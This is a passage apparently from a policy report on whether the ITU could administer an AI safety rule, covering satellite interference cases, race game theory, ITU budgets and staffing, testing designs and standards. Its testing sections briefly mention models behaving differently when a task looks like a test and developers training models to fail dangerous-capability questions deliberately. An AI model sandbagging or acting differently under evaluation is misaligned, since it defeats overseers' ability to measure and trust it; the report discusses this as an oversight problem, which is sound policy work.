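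Many people would want Norway and the United States to keep the service running, because it lets Iranians get around their government's censorship. This makes the case more relevant to AI. The Board had made a clear finding and the company had the technical means to comply, but the governments responsible objected to what compliance would achieve. A government ordered to stop its best AI model could likewise persuade itself that the model was too valuable to give up.

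### Interference with European satellites

In 2024, Ukraine, France, Sweden, the Netherlands and Luxembourg complained to the ITU about interference with satellite television and navigation signals. The satellites belonged to SES, Eutelsat and other operators, and the interference interrupted children's channels, according to Advanced Television's *EU satellites disrupted by Russia* (2024). The affected television and radio channels carried mainly Ukrainian programmes.

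Operators can locate this kind of jamming by comparing small differences in the arrival time and frequency of the same signal through two satellites. The Board considered the complaints at its meeting of 24 to 28 June 2024 and placed the sources in Russian locations including Kaliningrad and Moscow, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. It called the interference "extremely worrisome and unacceptable", according to The Record's *UN urges Russia to ‘immediately’ cease interference in European satellites*, and told Russia to stop any deliberate action at once. A Kremlin spokesman said he was unaware of the claims.

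The appeal had no visible effect. Minutes of an ITU Board meeting show that Sweden, France and Luxembourg were still reporting interference in 2025. The television satellites were not on the Board's agenda in July 2026. The interference may have stopped by then, or the governments may have seen no point in complaining again. At that meeting, Lithuania complained about continuing interference with satellite navigation and mobile networks and said Russia had not answered its reports.

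In July 2026, Russia brought its own complaint, saying that someone in Ukraine had been deliberately disrupting its Yamal 402 satellite since January 2025. The Board urged Ukraine to follow the rules. Fear of retaliation discourages interference in peacetime, but when two countries are at war, each may gain more from disrupting the other's signals than it loses from having its own disrupted.

### The jamming of BBC Persian

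In an earlier case, the complaint was against Iran. Around its disputed presidential election in June 2009, jamming disrupted the BBC's Persian television channel, which was carried on satellites run by the French operator Eutelsat. Eutelsat traced the signals to Iran, and France complained to the ITU. In March 2010 the Board urged Iran to find the source and eliminate it as a matter of the highest priority.

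The jamming continued intermittently, and foreign broadcasters were still reporting it in 2012. The Benton Institute's *Preventing Harmful Interference to Satellite Systems* records an undated statement about deliberate interference with satellites in general, in which the ITU admitted that its response had been "limited to appealing" for goodwill and mutual assistance.

The 2012 World Radiocommunication Conference revised Article 15 so that the duty to investigate now refers specifically to the ban on unnecessary transmissions and false or misleading signals. The change made it harder to argue that jamming was lawful, but gave the Board no means of stopping it.

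A British complaint about interference with BBC broadcasts on the short-wave frequency of 15,295 kHz ended better. China monitored the frequency and told the Board that it had found only the BBC's signal. British engineers have checked it every day since 26 March 2026 and detected no interference. The interference evidently stopped, but no public finding explains why, so it is hard to know how much credit the Board deserves.

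### Attacks on telecommunication networks

In 2026 the United Arab Emirates, acting for the Gulf states and Jordan, presented a draft resolution to the ITU Council and blamed Iran for attacks on civilian telecommunication networks in the region. The Council adopted the resolution by consensus. According to the Emirati state news agency WAM (2026), this was the first ITU resolution to condemn such attacks clearly.

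The resolution provides for monitoring, assessing and reporting on the effects of attacks. WAM mentions no penalty, and there is no public evidence that any government changed its military conduct because of the resolution. When Iran later complained to the Radio Regulations Board that the United States and Israel had damaged its own networks, the Board replied that the matter was outside its mandate. IT-Online reported that the Doha conference in November prioritized cooperation, technical assistance and sharing best practices to protect cables and satellites.

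Members might respond to an AI breach in much the same way, condemning it and asking the secretariat to report on it even if they could not agree on a penalty.

### Why most states comply anyway

The Board's cases are mostly ones that governments could not settle themselves, so they give a misleading picture of the whole system. Much interference comes from faulty equipment or a badly aimed antenna, and the operator responsible usually has good reason to fix the fault, since its own signal may be suffering too. Regulators also write the international limits into national licences, so an engineer who follows the licence complies with the treaty without thinking about it.

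Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that states generally intend to keep their treaties. They attributed most breaches to unclear rules or a lack of capacity, and thought discussion and technical help worked better than punishment. But George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is often high because treaties require little that states would not have done anyway, and that deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement.

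Interference from Italian FM radio stations supports the sceptics' case. Italy has disrupted its neighbours' broadcasts for many years, although it is on friendly terms with them and has plenty of engineers. To comply, it would have to close or move stations at home. The Board said in July that it was deeply disappointed by the lack of progress, and a ninth multilateral meeting on the problem was due in September 2026. The European Commission has opened infringement proceedings, which can eventually lead to fines. The ITU cannot impose fines, so the Commission's proceedings may worry Italy more.

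Chayes and Chayes explain accidental interference well, and their approach would suit a state that filed an AI notice late because it had too few trained officials. The analysis by Downs and his colleagues applies better to the duty to stop, which would impose a large burden that a developer could avoid by cheating.

### Agreeing on a frequency and stopping an AI model

Game theory helps explain the difference. Suppose countries A and B each want to run a radio station near their shared border. Two channels are available, and channel 1 reaches more listeners. If both countries choose the same channel, neither station is audible. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

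| | B uses channel 1 | B uses channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses channel 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| A uses channel 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

This is a coordination problem. Once the countries have agreed that A will use channel 1 and B channel 2, neither gains by breaking the agreement. B would prefer channel 1, but moving there alone would cut its payoff from 2 to 0. The only policing the agreement needs is a way to correct mistakes.

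Now suppose that each country has a developer whose model has failed a listed test, and must decide whether to stop it.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B stops, A gets 3 by continuing and 2 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by stopping. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both stopped. A promise to stop does not change this unless a party loses something by breaking it.

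### Krasner on who gets the better channel

Coordination problems can involve serious conflict. The first table has two stable agreements, and each country prefers a different one. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that scholars of international cooperation had paid too much attention to cheating and too little to how states choose between agreements. In global communications, he wrote, states often disagreed about which workable arrangement to adopt, and power determined which one they chose.

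Krasner described three ways a strong state can use power. It can decide who takes part, shape the rules (by moving first, for example) or change the payoffs through threats and rewards. If state A starts broadcasting on channel 1 before talks begin, state B's best remaining choice is channel 2. Rich countries had a similar advantage with satellites, because the first-come, first-served rule favoured states that could launch early. Poorer countries used their votes at the ITU, and their ability to cause interference, to win some reserved orbital positions in the 1980s.

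His argument shows that coordination rules are not neutral. It also explains why weaker states may comply with an arrangement they dislike, since leaving it on their own would make them worse off. But it applies less well to the second table, where a powerful state may get the agreement it wants and still gain by breaking it.

### Where the three parts of the sample rule fit

The duty to notify is partly a coordination problem, because governments have to choose a common form, a unit for counting operations and a deadline. Filing an honest notice is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because each government could gain by hiding its most important training run. The gain is fairly small, though, and a government caught hiding a run could lose access to later notices.

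Testing is also mixed. Developers that sell abroad would benefit from a single method, even if each would prefer the one its own laboratory already uses. This is Krasner's problem, and the United States and China would have the most influence over the choice. But a state could protect its company by running an easy version of the test or leaving out the worst result, so honest reporting of failures belongs in the second table.

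The duty to stop belongs in the second table if the payoffs there are right. The main disagreement about an AI race is over whether they are.

### Is an AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Governments arguably face a prisoner's dilemma, because one that stops training a model might lose markets and military advantage to one that continues, and might never catch up. The country with the model gets most of the benefits of continuing, while the whole world shares the risks. A model that has failed a test may still be very profitable, and outsiders cannot easily see whether its training has stopped.

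*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race. Each team can move faster by taking less care, and the first to finish wins. The danger can grow as more teams join and as teams learn more about one another's progress. The sample rule could have this second effect, because a register of training runs would give governments this kind of information. Notices would be safer if combined with a working duty to stop.

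The opposing case is that a serious accident would hurt the country that caused it. Suppose that one country continuing alone creates a risk that costs both countries 1.5 points on average. If the second country continues too, the cost rises only to 2, because much of the danger already exists. The payoffs then change as follows:

- If both stop, each still gets 2.
- If one continues alone, it gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the other gets 0 − 1.5 = −1.5.
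- If both continue, each gets 1 − 2 = −1.

Each country now prefers to stop if the other stops, but still prefers to continue if the other continues. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. It resembles the frequency problem because neither side gains by leaving a good agreement. Both countries agree on the best outcome, so the obstacle is doubt about what the other side will do.

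The result depends on the assumption that a second project adds little danger. If it added another 1.5 points, stopping would be better for each country whatever the other did, and a treaty would hardly be necessary. If governments thought accidents very unlikely, the original prisoner's dilemma would return.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied similar reasoning to companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They found that cooperation becomes easier when companies trust one another, gain more from cooperating, lose less if others cheat, gain less from cheating themselves, and expect a bad result if everyone cheats. A treaty could improve several of these conditions, but it could not make a government believe in a danger that its own experts doubted.

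Whether countries face an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma probably depends on which test on the list is involved. A model that helps a novice make a contagious biological weapon threatens every country, including the one that trained it, so the assurance game seems the better description. Armed forces may want a model that can break into protected networks, so the prisoner's dilemma is the safer assumption for that test.

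### The detection and penalties each case requires

In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating adds 1 point whatever the other country does. A penalty deters cheating only if its size multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than 1. If other states would detect half of all breaches, the penalty must exceed 2 points, the whole value of an agreement that both sides keep. If they would detect one in ten, it must exceed 10 points.

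States could also rely on retaliation, with each side permanently resuming its own training once it catches the other cheating. If a government values each future round at 80 per cent of the one before, it would need to face at least a one-in-four chance of detection in every round to find cheating unattractive. But this assumes that the game continues. A government that expected one secret training run to give it a permanent lead would have much less reason to fear retaliation.

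A treaty for this case would therefore need a way to detect a breach while training was still under way, and penalties that took effect without a new vote. Losing protection in a register or being criticized on a web page would be too light a penalty. Losing chip supplies or access to large markets might be heavy enough, but states would have to write those penalties into a separate treaty or their own laws.

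The assurance game is less demanding because, with the payoffs above, a country expects to do better by stopping if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to stop. Heavy penalties would matter less than early, believable evidence of stopping, such as a notice that a run has ended and a way for the other side to check it. States would also need the right to resume if the evidence showed that others had continued.

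False alarms would be a particular danger, because a country that wrongly believed the other had resumed training would have a reason to resume too. Under the ITU's procedure in Article 15, governments compare measurements, contact each other privately and acknowledge a complaint without admitting fault. These steps could help clear up an honest mistake before both sides started training again, but for AI, governments would have to complete them within days.

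## What the secretariat could inspect and test

To clear up a false alarm within days, governments would need somebody who could examine a training run or a model at short notice. The ITU's secretariat is the obvious candidate because it would already receive the notices. But examining runs and models goes well beyond filing notices, and the ITU is already short of money and engineers for its radio work.

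### What a technical staff would have to do

Checking that notices are complete would take two or three people if governments filed 20 a year. They could also estimate the amount of computation used in each training run from the chips and dates in the notice, and again from the size of the model and its training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model processes. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 operations. If the two estimates differed by a factor of five, staff would have good reason to question the notice.

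The formula is less reliable for some newer methods. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Developers also have models generate large numbers of trial answers and learn from the best ones, and the treaty would have to specify whether the computing power used to generate those answers counts.

Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes far more work. For hacking, testers build a copy of a company network and let the model try to break in. For biology, they can compare novices who use the model with novices who have only the Internet. They also have to get around the model's safeguards, or they may measure how often it refuses instead of what it can do. Detecting an ability takes many attempts if the model rarely succeeds. If it succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts, testers who make ten attempts will miss the ability about 90 per cent of the time, and they need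 about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it.

Staff would have to keep their work secret, because a detailed record of how a model broke into a network would help criminals, and a version of the model without safeguards would help them even more. Staff might also have to investigate incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, where much of the evidence was in OpenAI's own records. They would have to work fast, since a company may want to release a model within weeks of finishing it. If a test took six months, the company's government would have to either delay a product that might be harmless or allow the release of one that might be dangerous.

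The sample rule requires states to do the testing and gives the ITU no right to use the model, read a developer's records or enter a data centre, so the ITU would lack the access it needs for most of this work. The treaty would need an extra clause for the ITU to run tests from Geneva.

### The ITU's budget

The ITU planned to spend 164.3 million Swiss francs in 2025 and spent about 156 million, according to its *Allocations of Savings Achieved in 2025 Budget Implementation* (2026). It employs roughly 700 people, more than 100 of them in the Radiocommunication Bureau. Member States are expected to provide about 70 per cent of its revenue for 2028 to 2031, with most of the rest coming from publications, satellite filings and companies' membership fees.

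States pay the ITU in units whose value has not changed since 2006, although prices in Geneva have risen by 10.5 per cent. In ITU's *Draft Financial Plan for 2028-2031* (2026), the secretariat calculated that keeping pace with prices would have brought in another 54.6 million francs over four years. States can also reduce the number of units they pay by up to 15 per cent. The United States has traditionally paid 30 units, or about 9.5 million francs a year, so a 15 per cent cut would cost the ITU 1.4 million francs a year. An AI inspectorate funded this way would depend on the goodwill of a government whose companies it was inspecting.

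ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026) records that members owed the ITU 37.3 million francs at the end of 2025, equal to nearly a quarter of that year's spending. The Council also approved a budget for 2026 and 2027 with a 6 million franc gap that the secretariat must close through savings. By May 2026 the secretariat had found half of those savings, mainly by cutting travel and outside contracts. Forty-two employees had also left through voluntary separation schemes, and the Council set aside 2.5 million francs for further departures.

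### People and money for AI

ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) says that the secretariat counted more than 100 AI activities in a review finished at the end of 2025, and identified over 40 staff as "active AI curators". These are people across the organisation who contribute to the AI for Good programme, not necessarily full-time AI specialists. They run summits, courses, competitions and standards projects. The ITU also helps to run the secretariat of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. None of the activities in the review's summary involves testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. The nearest is probably an online "sandbox" that offers researchers computing power, data and models for their own experiments.

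In 2026 Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin asked the Council for 1 million francs from the previous year's savings to spend on AI. Councillors wanted to know how the secretariat would spend it, and some would not decide on the savings until they had more detail. The revised request was for 18 consultants and short-term project staff over two years, or about 28,000 francs per person per year, so the contracts must be short or part-time. Their work includes publicity, finding sponsors, maintaining a database of standards and advising developing countries. The Council approved the money in May.

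The deputy secretary-general described the sum as working capital to cover gaps between sponsorships, which normally fund the programme. Sponsorship suits a summit but would be a serious problem for an inspector. Google's charitable arm, for instance, is a partner in an ITU scheme to train teachers in AI, while Google itself develops models that the sample rule might cover. The partnership is not a concern for teacher training, but a testing team that took money from the same source could not expect other developers to trust its results.

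### The financial plan for 2028 to 2031

The Doha conference approved the financial plan for 2028 to 2031, according to InfoCom's *Η ITU θέτει προτεραιότητες για AI και ανθεκτικά δίκτυα* (2026). The adopted figures are not yet public, so the best guide is the secretariat's draft of March 2026. In it, the secretariat proposed spending about 647 million francs over the four years, or 162 million a year, with nearly a third going to radio spectrum and satellites. It also expected to need a moderate reduction in staff.

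The draft contained no stable funding for AI. The secretariat listed this among the items it wanted to include but could not afford, along with new computer systems and carrying out conference decisions. When the Council discussed the draft, several members thought it was too early for a dedicated AI fund and wanted AI for Good to remain voluntarily funded. Others doubted that voluntary contributions were enough for the ITU's ambitions.

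Delegates in Doha may have added some funding for AI, but they are very unlikely to have budgeted for testing models, since the AI priorities that IT-Online listed do not include testing. The secretariat had not proposed a higher contributory unit, and under its plans any increase would take effect only in 2032.

A later conference could give the ITU the job of running an AI register without funding it. In the four years before the 2026 Council, three world conferences passed resolutions that they estimated would need more than 15 million francs beyond the approved financial plans. When resolutions are unfunded, the secretariat has to find savings, look for donors or leave the work undone.

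### Whether radio engineers could check AI models

The ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau already examines complicated technical filings from governments, including estimates of interference between satellites not yet built. It also has long experience of telling governments when their filings don't meet the requirements. Supporters of the ITU as host can point to this work in response to the common objection that it lacks expertise in AI.

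Experience with satellite filings would help the Radiocommunication Bureau's staff check notices of AI training runs, but it would do little to prepare them to test AI models. An engineer who has spent years finding errors in filings could probably learn to spot an implausible training notice within a few months. The Bureau compares the data in a filing with agreed limits by agreed methods, so two engineers with the same filing should reach the same result. Two teams testing the same AI model may get different results because one finds a better way of prompting it or gives it better tools. Some models also behave differently when a task looks like a test, which is not a problem with satellite filings.

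The Bureau has no engineers to spare. It handles one type of satellite filing about 14 months late and the others on time, but its workload keeps growing. After China's filings of December 2025, another operator announced plans for a million satellites. The Bureau's director told the Council that he needed three more engineers to clear the backlog and that the million francs on offer would pay for two and a half. Recruits might take up to a year to train. The secretariat also warned that some of the Bureau's systems depend on one employee's knowledge.

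Filing fees have not solved the problem. They brought in 16.2 million francs in 2024 and 2025 together, little more than half of what the ITU budgeted for the following two years. Councillors complained that the work costs considerably more than the fees bring in. The backlog also delays the income, because the ITU's accounting rules let it count a fee as revenue only once it has done the work. If the Bureau lent engineers to an AI register, satellite operators would wait longer for a service they pay for.

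With a 14-month delay, a developer could finish a three-month training run and sell the model for 11 months before the ITU gave an answer.

### The British and European comparison

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its budget is about 70 million francs, or more than two-fifths of the ITU's. By the end of 2025 it had tested over 30 models, some before their release. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it cannot stop a release.

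The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has more than 125 staff, but many of them work on research funding and other policy. Its strength is its legal powers. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models to test them, and require developers to restrict or withdraw models from the European market. The office also relies on outside specialists, and in 2025 it invited bids for testing work worth about €9 million.

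| Body | Staff | Money | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU, AI for Good contracts | 18 consultants and short-term staff | CHF 1 million over two years | None to unreleased models |
| ITU, satellite filings | Part of a bureau of more than 100 | About CHF 8 million a year in fees | Data that governments file |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year | Some unreleased models, by agreement |
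| EU AI Office | More than 125, on all its work | Commission budget, including about €9 million for outside testing | Legal right to information and to test models |

The British institute also benefits from its location and nationality. It can recruit from London's AI companies and use security-cleared staff, and the British government can share intelligence with it. An ITU inspectorate would find all of this harder, because the ITU's members include states that spy on one another.

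### What three designs would cost

The ITU could test models itself, record the results of national institutes, or attach a separately funded technical body. The estimates below assume that developers train 20 models above the threshold each year and that each post costs 260,000 francs a year. About 200,000 francs of that is for the engineer, a figure based on the Bureau's backlog money if it lasts two years. The rest is overhead, set at 23.7 per cent of the total, the rate the secretariat has proposed for satellite filings.

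| Design | Extra staff | Yearly cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by the ITU itself | 100 | CHF 41 million | Leaks |
| National institutes, with the ITU recording results | 14 | CHF 4.6 million, plus the institutes' own costs | Dependence on the states under scrutiny |
| Separate technical body | 100 | CHF 50 million | Capture by funders and developers |

These figures are rough. They are probably too low for the two designs that involve testing, since the British institute spends more, though it also funds research.

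### Testing by the ITU itself

If ten people spent six weeks on each of 20 models, the ITU would need about 27 full-time testers. It would also need perhaps 25 people to develop new tests, 15 to run the software and computers, ten for information security, eight for incidents, five for notices, and ten lawyers and managers. These 100 posts would cost 26 million francs a year. Computing power, secure rooms and outside biology laboratories would cost another 15 million, though that figure is little more than a guess.

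The total equals a quarter of the ITU's 2025 budget. If all Member States shared it in proportion to their current contributions, each would pay 36 per cent more. Most of them have no frontier developer and joined the ITU for other reasons, so they would probably not agree.

Leaks would be the greatest danger. One office would hold test results, and possibly unreleased models, from every leading developer, and intelligence services would certainly try to gain access. The ITU has to recruit from as many countries as it reasonably can, which is a sound principle for an international organisation, but American and Chinese developers would each worry about ITU staff from the other country. If a secret leaked, the ITU's legal immunity would make it difficult for the developer to sue.

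The secure rooms would probably have to be outside the ITU's premises. The ITU plans to demolish one of its three Geneva buildings and begin foundation work between October 2028 and August 2029, while staff share desks in the other two.

### National institutes with an ITU record

Under this design, each government would have its own institute test its models, or use another state's institute if it had none. The ITU would accredit the institutes and record who tested each model, by which method and with what result. The International Civil Aviation Organization similarly audits national regulators and leaves them to inspect the airlines.

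The ITU might need 14 staff: three for notices, four to audit institutes, three to compare results, two for a secure database, and two for law and management. With 1 million francs for travel and outside experts, this would cost about 4.6 million francs a year. That is nine times the yearly sum for AI for Good contracts, but it would add only about 4 per cent to states' contributions. If the ITU charged the same fee as for a satellite filing, the fees would cover less than a tenth of the cost.

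This design is also the fastest. A national institute could report a failed test to its government the same day, and the government could order the company to stop without waiting for the ITU. Confidential material would stay in the country that already has it.

The weakness of relying on national institutes is that each state would evaluate its own developers' models. If a government pressed its institute to make a test easy, an ITU auditor who saw only the paperwork might not notice. Honest institutes can also disagree. When institutes from several countries tested the same models together in 2024 and 2025, they found that small differences in method could change the results.

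The treaty could require a second institute to retest four of the 20 models each year, chosen at random after the first results are in. Neither the United States nor China would hand an unreleased model to the other's institute, but both might accept Singapore's or another agreed in advance. The second team could work at the developer's premises so that the model never left the building. A state that passed a dangerous model would then risk exposure, though a one-in-five chance of a repeat test may not be enough to deter it.

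### A separate technical body

States could instead create a testing body with its own budget and governing council, attached to the ITU for administrative purposes. The World Health Organization has had a cancer research agency of this kind since 1965, which a smaller group of states governs and funds. The ITU has experience handling outside money. Its development bureau worked on 106 projects worth 79.7 million francs in 2025, and most of the new funding came from external partners, according to ITU's *Report on the Implementation of the Strategic Plan* (2026).

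The body would need about 100 people, as the in-house design would. Its estimated cost is 9 million francs higher because the estimate assumes it would pay its 90 technical staff 50% more, outside the UN salary scale. Even that might not attract the best testers, who can earn far more at the companies they would be checking. Ten states could fund the body at 5 million francs each, or developers could pay 2.5 million francs per model.

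Both sources of money carry a risk of capture. A government whose leading company had just failed a test could threaten to stop paying, and staff who hoped to work for a developer later might hesitate to fail its model. States could reduce these risks by paying several years in advance, barring direct payments from companies and making testers wait before taking jobs with developers. A separate body with its own premises and security rules would also leak less easily than the ITU's ordinary secretariat, but it would still hold everyone's secrets in one place.

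National institutes are the only realistic choice of the three for a government that wants to start soon, because some already exist and the ITU's share of the work is affordable. A separate body would make more sense later, if states came to distrust one another's results and were willing to pay for an alternative. It would take years to staff and equip, and its founding treaty would have to oblige states to give it access to unreleased models. Otherwise it might be able to test only models that were already on sale.

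## Working through standards instead of a treaty

National institutes could test frontier models without a treaty, but governments could compare the results only if the institutes used the same methods. The ITU has written common technical methods since the age of the telegraph, and it can do this without a treaty conference. A government could therefore pursue testing, the second part of the sample rule, through an ITU standard that national laws or customers then require.

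### AI for Good and its commission

Most of the ITU's public work on AI falls under AI for Good, a programme that began in 2017 and has more than 50 UN partners. Its best-known part is the annual summit in Geneva. In July 2026 the summit and a related forum drew over 12,000 people from 177 countries, according to eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026). The programme also runs start-up competitions, courses and almost daily webinars. People at the summit can exchange ideas and form partnerships, but they do not vote on rules, and the speakers' recommendations are not binding.

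The ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission at the 2026 summit. Its co-chairs are President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, as Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) reported. The 44 founding members include the presidents of Estonia and Iceland, ministers from Singapore and Nigeria, and the chief executives of Qualcomm, Vodafone and the AI developer Cohere, according to Compare the Cloud's *ITU and Salesforce unite 44 world leaders in new AI commission*. Executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese equipment maker ZTE are also members, but the American and Chinese governments are not.

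According to the ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview*, the commission's purpose is to "help identify practical pathways" towards trust and responsible innovation. Its planned subjects include the limits of large language models and the concentration of computing power. It can advise on these but cannot make rules. The ITU modelled it on the Broadband Commission, which it set up with UNESCO in 2010 to promote Internet access. Stokel-Walker points out that a quarter of the world's people are still offline after 15 years of that commission's advocacy. This is a harsh way to judge an advisory body, which cannot build networks itself, but it does show how little such a body can promise.

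Critics of the commission's membership complained in an open letter to the ITU's secretary-general that it had no representatives from civil society or universities, and said that states and companies should not shape AI governance alone. One signatory, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, argued that civil society groups are the first to hear from people harmed by AI. The campaign group Access Now organised a rival event called "Not AI for Good". The commission's ITU website lists civil society among the groups the commission brings together, but the members named in press reports are mostly politicians, UN officials and company executives. Adding civil society members might well improve the commission's advice, but the advice would still not be binding.

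### What the resolutions on AI can require

ITU conferences have also passed resolutions on AI. The 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest adopted Resolution 214, on AI and telecommunications. In 2024 the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, which directs the ITU's standards work, adopted Resolution 101 in New Delhi. The ITU (2025) told a UN commission that Resolution 214 guides its AI programme and that Resolution 101 emphasises its recognised role in trusted AI standards. In 2025 a development conference in Baku adopted Resolution 91, which the secretariat carries out through training and through AI tools for planning networks.

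Resolutions like these can instruct the secretariat to start projects, hold workshops and report on progress. The secretary-general reports to the ITU Council on Resolution 214, for example, and in 2025 the Council responded by calling for more AI activities and more help for the least developed countries. But a resolution can only invite or encourage governments and companies to act. A state can ignore a resolution without breaking a treaty, and an AI developer that is not an ITU member may never hear of it.

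The AI text agreed in Doha in November 2026 belongs in the same category. Its exact wording is not yet public. According to IT-Online's summary, members want to support standards and best practices meant to make information and communication technologies more efficient and resilient. A separate priority covers AI in "smart" cities and villages. The Doha text gives the secretariat a reason to continue its work on AI standards but does not require any developer to test a model.

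### How a Recommendation is made

An ITU standard, or Recommendation, usually begins with a proposal from a member. In September 2025, for instance, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed research institute, the electricity company State Grid and a Chinese laboratory proposed ITU's *Performance evaluation methods for large language model inference service* (2025), which would set out how to measure things like how quickly a model begins to answer. If the relevant study group accepts a proposal, editors from among the members draft the text and other members comment on it. The group then uses one of two approval procedures.

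Most technical texts go through the faster alternative approval process. As ITU's *About AAP* explains, the study group first "consents" to a draft, meaning that it considers the text mature enough for approval. Member States, Sector Members and Associates (organisations that join a single study group) then have four weeks to comment. If they send only editorial corrections, approval is automatic. Otherwise, experts revise the text and post it for another three weeks of comment. If more comments arrive, the study group can decide at a meeting, where one government alone cannot normally block approval.

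The traditional approval process is for texts with policy or regulatory implications. The study group "determines" that a draft is ready, and the ITU then formally consults all Member States. At least 70 per cent of the governments that reply must agree to let the group consider approval, and the text then passes only if no Member State at the meeting opposes it. Companies can argue for changes, but only governments have this veto. A government that sees policy or regulatory implications in a text under the faster procedure can have it moved to the traditional one.

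Three recent standards on AI show how much the timing varies.

| Standard | Procedure | Work began | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F.748.44, benchmarks for foundation models | Alternative | June 2024 | Approved March 2025 | 9 months |
| F.748.57, assessing generative AI in multimedia applications | Traditional | August 2023 | Approved October 2025 | 26 months |
| X.2213, security guidelines for generative AI services | Traditional | February 2024 | Determined June 2026 | 28 months, before final approval |

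Drafting takes much of the time, but the traditional procedure also adds a long wait. ITU formally consulted governments on F.748.57 in April 2025 through a circular from its standardization bureau, *电信标准化局第24号通函* (2025). The study group approved the text six months later, after changes in response to comments. By contrast, F.748.44 went from consent to approval in only 51 days.

A test that decides whether a company may release a model has regulatory implications, so it would probably have to go through the traditional procedure, where the United States or China could block it alone. At a treaty conference, either country could be outvoted and would then have to decide whether to stay out of the treaty. A standard does not need ratification, but in this respect it is harder to adopt than a treaty.

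### F.748.44, a benchmark for foundation models

Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, and frontier models are the most capable of them. F.748.44 sets out how to compare such models on a common set of tasks. ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) states that the purpose is to help companies analyse and improve their models and to help users choose products.

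The standard covers the abilities to test, the test data, the method and the software tools. It has requirements for understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment* describes test data that include multiple-choice and open-ended questions at different levels of difficulty. Testers can score the answers automatically or have people judge them. A bank choosing between two models for its customer service could use such tests to see which understands questions better and makes fewer mistakes.

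None of the standard's headings concerns dangerous capabilities. A model could do well on all six qualities and still guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If anything, high scores for knowledge and reasoning would be a reason to test it for that ability. F.748.44 therefore could not serve as the test in part two of the sample rule, although its general procedures for choosing questions and scoring answers might help in writing that test.

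Related standards do not test whether a model could help someone attack a hospital's network. F.748.77, which the ITU approved in December 2025, sets out a general process for assessing foundation models, with criteria that include security, accuracy and ease of interaction. The X.2213 guidelines cover the security of services that use generative AI.

The ITU names four editors of F.748.44 (Xu Han, Sun Li, Yuntao Wang and Qing Liu) but not their employers. Wang was also an editor of F.748.57, whose listed supporters are the Chinese government, Baidu, China Mobile, China Unicom and a digital currency institute of China's central bank, according to ITU's *Technical requirements and assessment methods of generative artificial intelligence enabled multimedia applications* (2025).

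CAICT is leading the effort to put F.748.44 into use. The standard's backers are building a testing system based on it, which they describe as global public infrastructure for AI evaluation. At the July 2026 summit, they launched an international initiative to develop the system with others. The ITU also held a workshop on AI benchmarking that week. These are early steps, and there is no public sign that any government requires the tests.

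A standard on dangerous capabilities would also need to keep its test questions secret, a problem that F.748.44 mostly avoids. Anyone can download ITU Recommendations for free. A published list of questions about making a pathogen could help criminals, and developers could train a model to do well on the questions or to fail them deliberately. The standard would have to describe the method in public and leave the questions with national institutes, which would need to keep them equally difficult across countries.

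### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

National law is the most direct route. A legislature can require companies to follow a standard by naming it in law, much as the Radio Regulations make some Recommendations binding by reference. The USB-C connector, for example, was a voluntary industry standard until a European Union directive required it on new phones sold in the EU from the end of 2024. Apple had used its own connector on the iPhone for years but switched before the deadline.

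Governments can also use their power as buyers. American federal agencies must make their websites and software accessible to people with disabilities, under rules that refer to guidelines from the World Wide Web Consortium, a voluntary standards body. A company that never sells to the government can ignore these rules. Similarly, a health ministry could refuse to buy any AI model that lacked results from an agreed set of tests. This requirement would affect only developers that wanted the contract.

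Private contracts can have a similar effect. Shops that accept payment cards must follow a data security standard written by the card companies, because their agreements with banks require it. An insurer or a cloud provider could make tests for dangerous capabilities a condition of doing business with an AI developer. At the Geneva summit, Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), another standards body, said that international standards give a company credibility and access to markets, and make it "more bankable". That is plausible for a start-up seeking customers, but a developer with its own data centres and plenty of investors would feel less pressure to adopt them.

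Trade rules bind governments rather than companies. Under the World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. In 2002 Peru successfully challenged an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for a single species. Peru won partly because the EU had not based its rule on a voluntary Codex standard, which allowed other species to carry the name with a qualification, such as "Pacific sardines".

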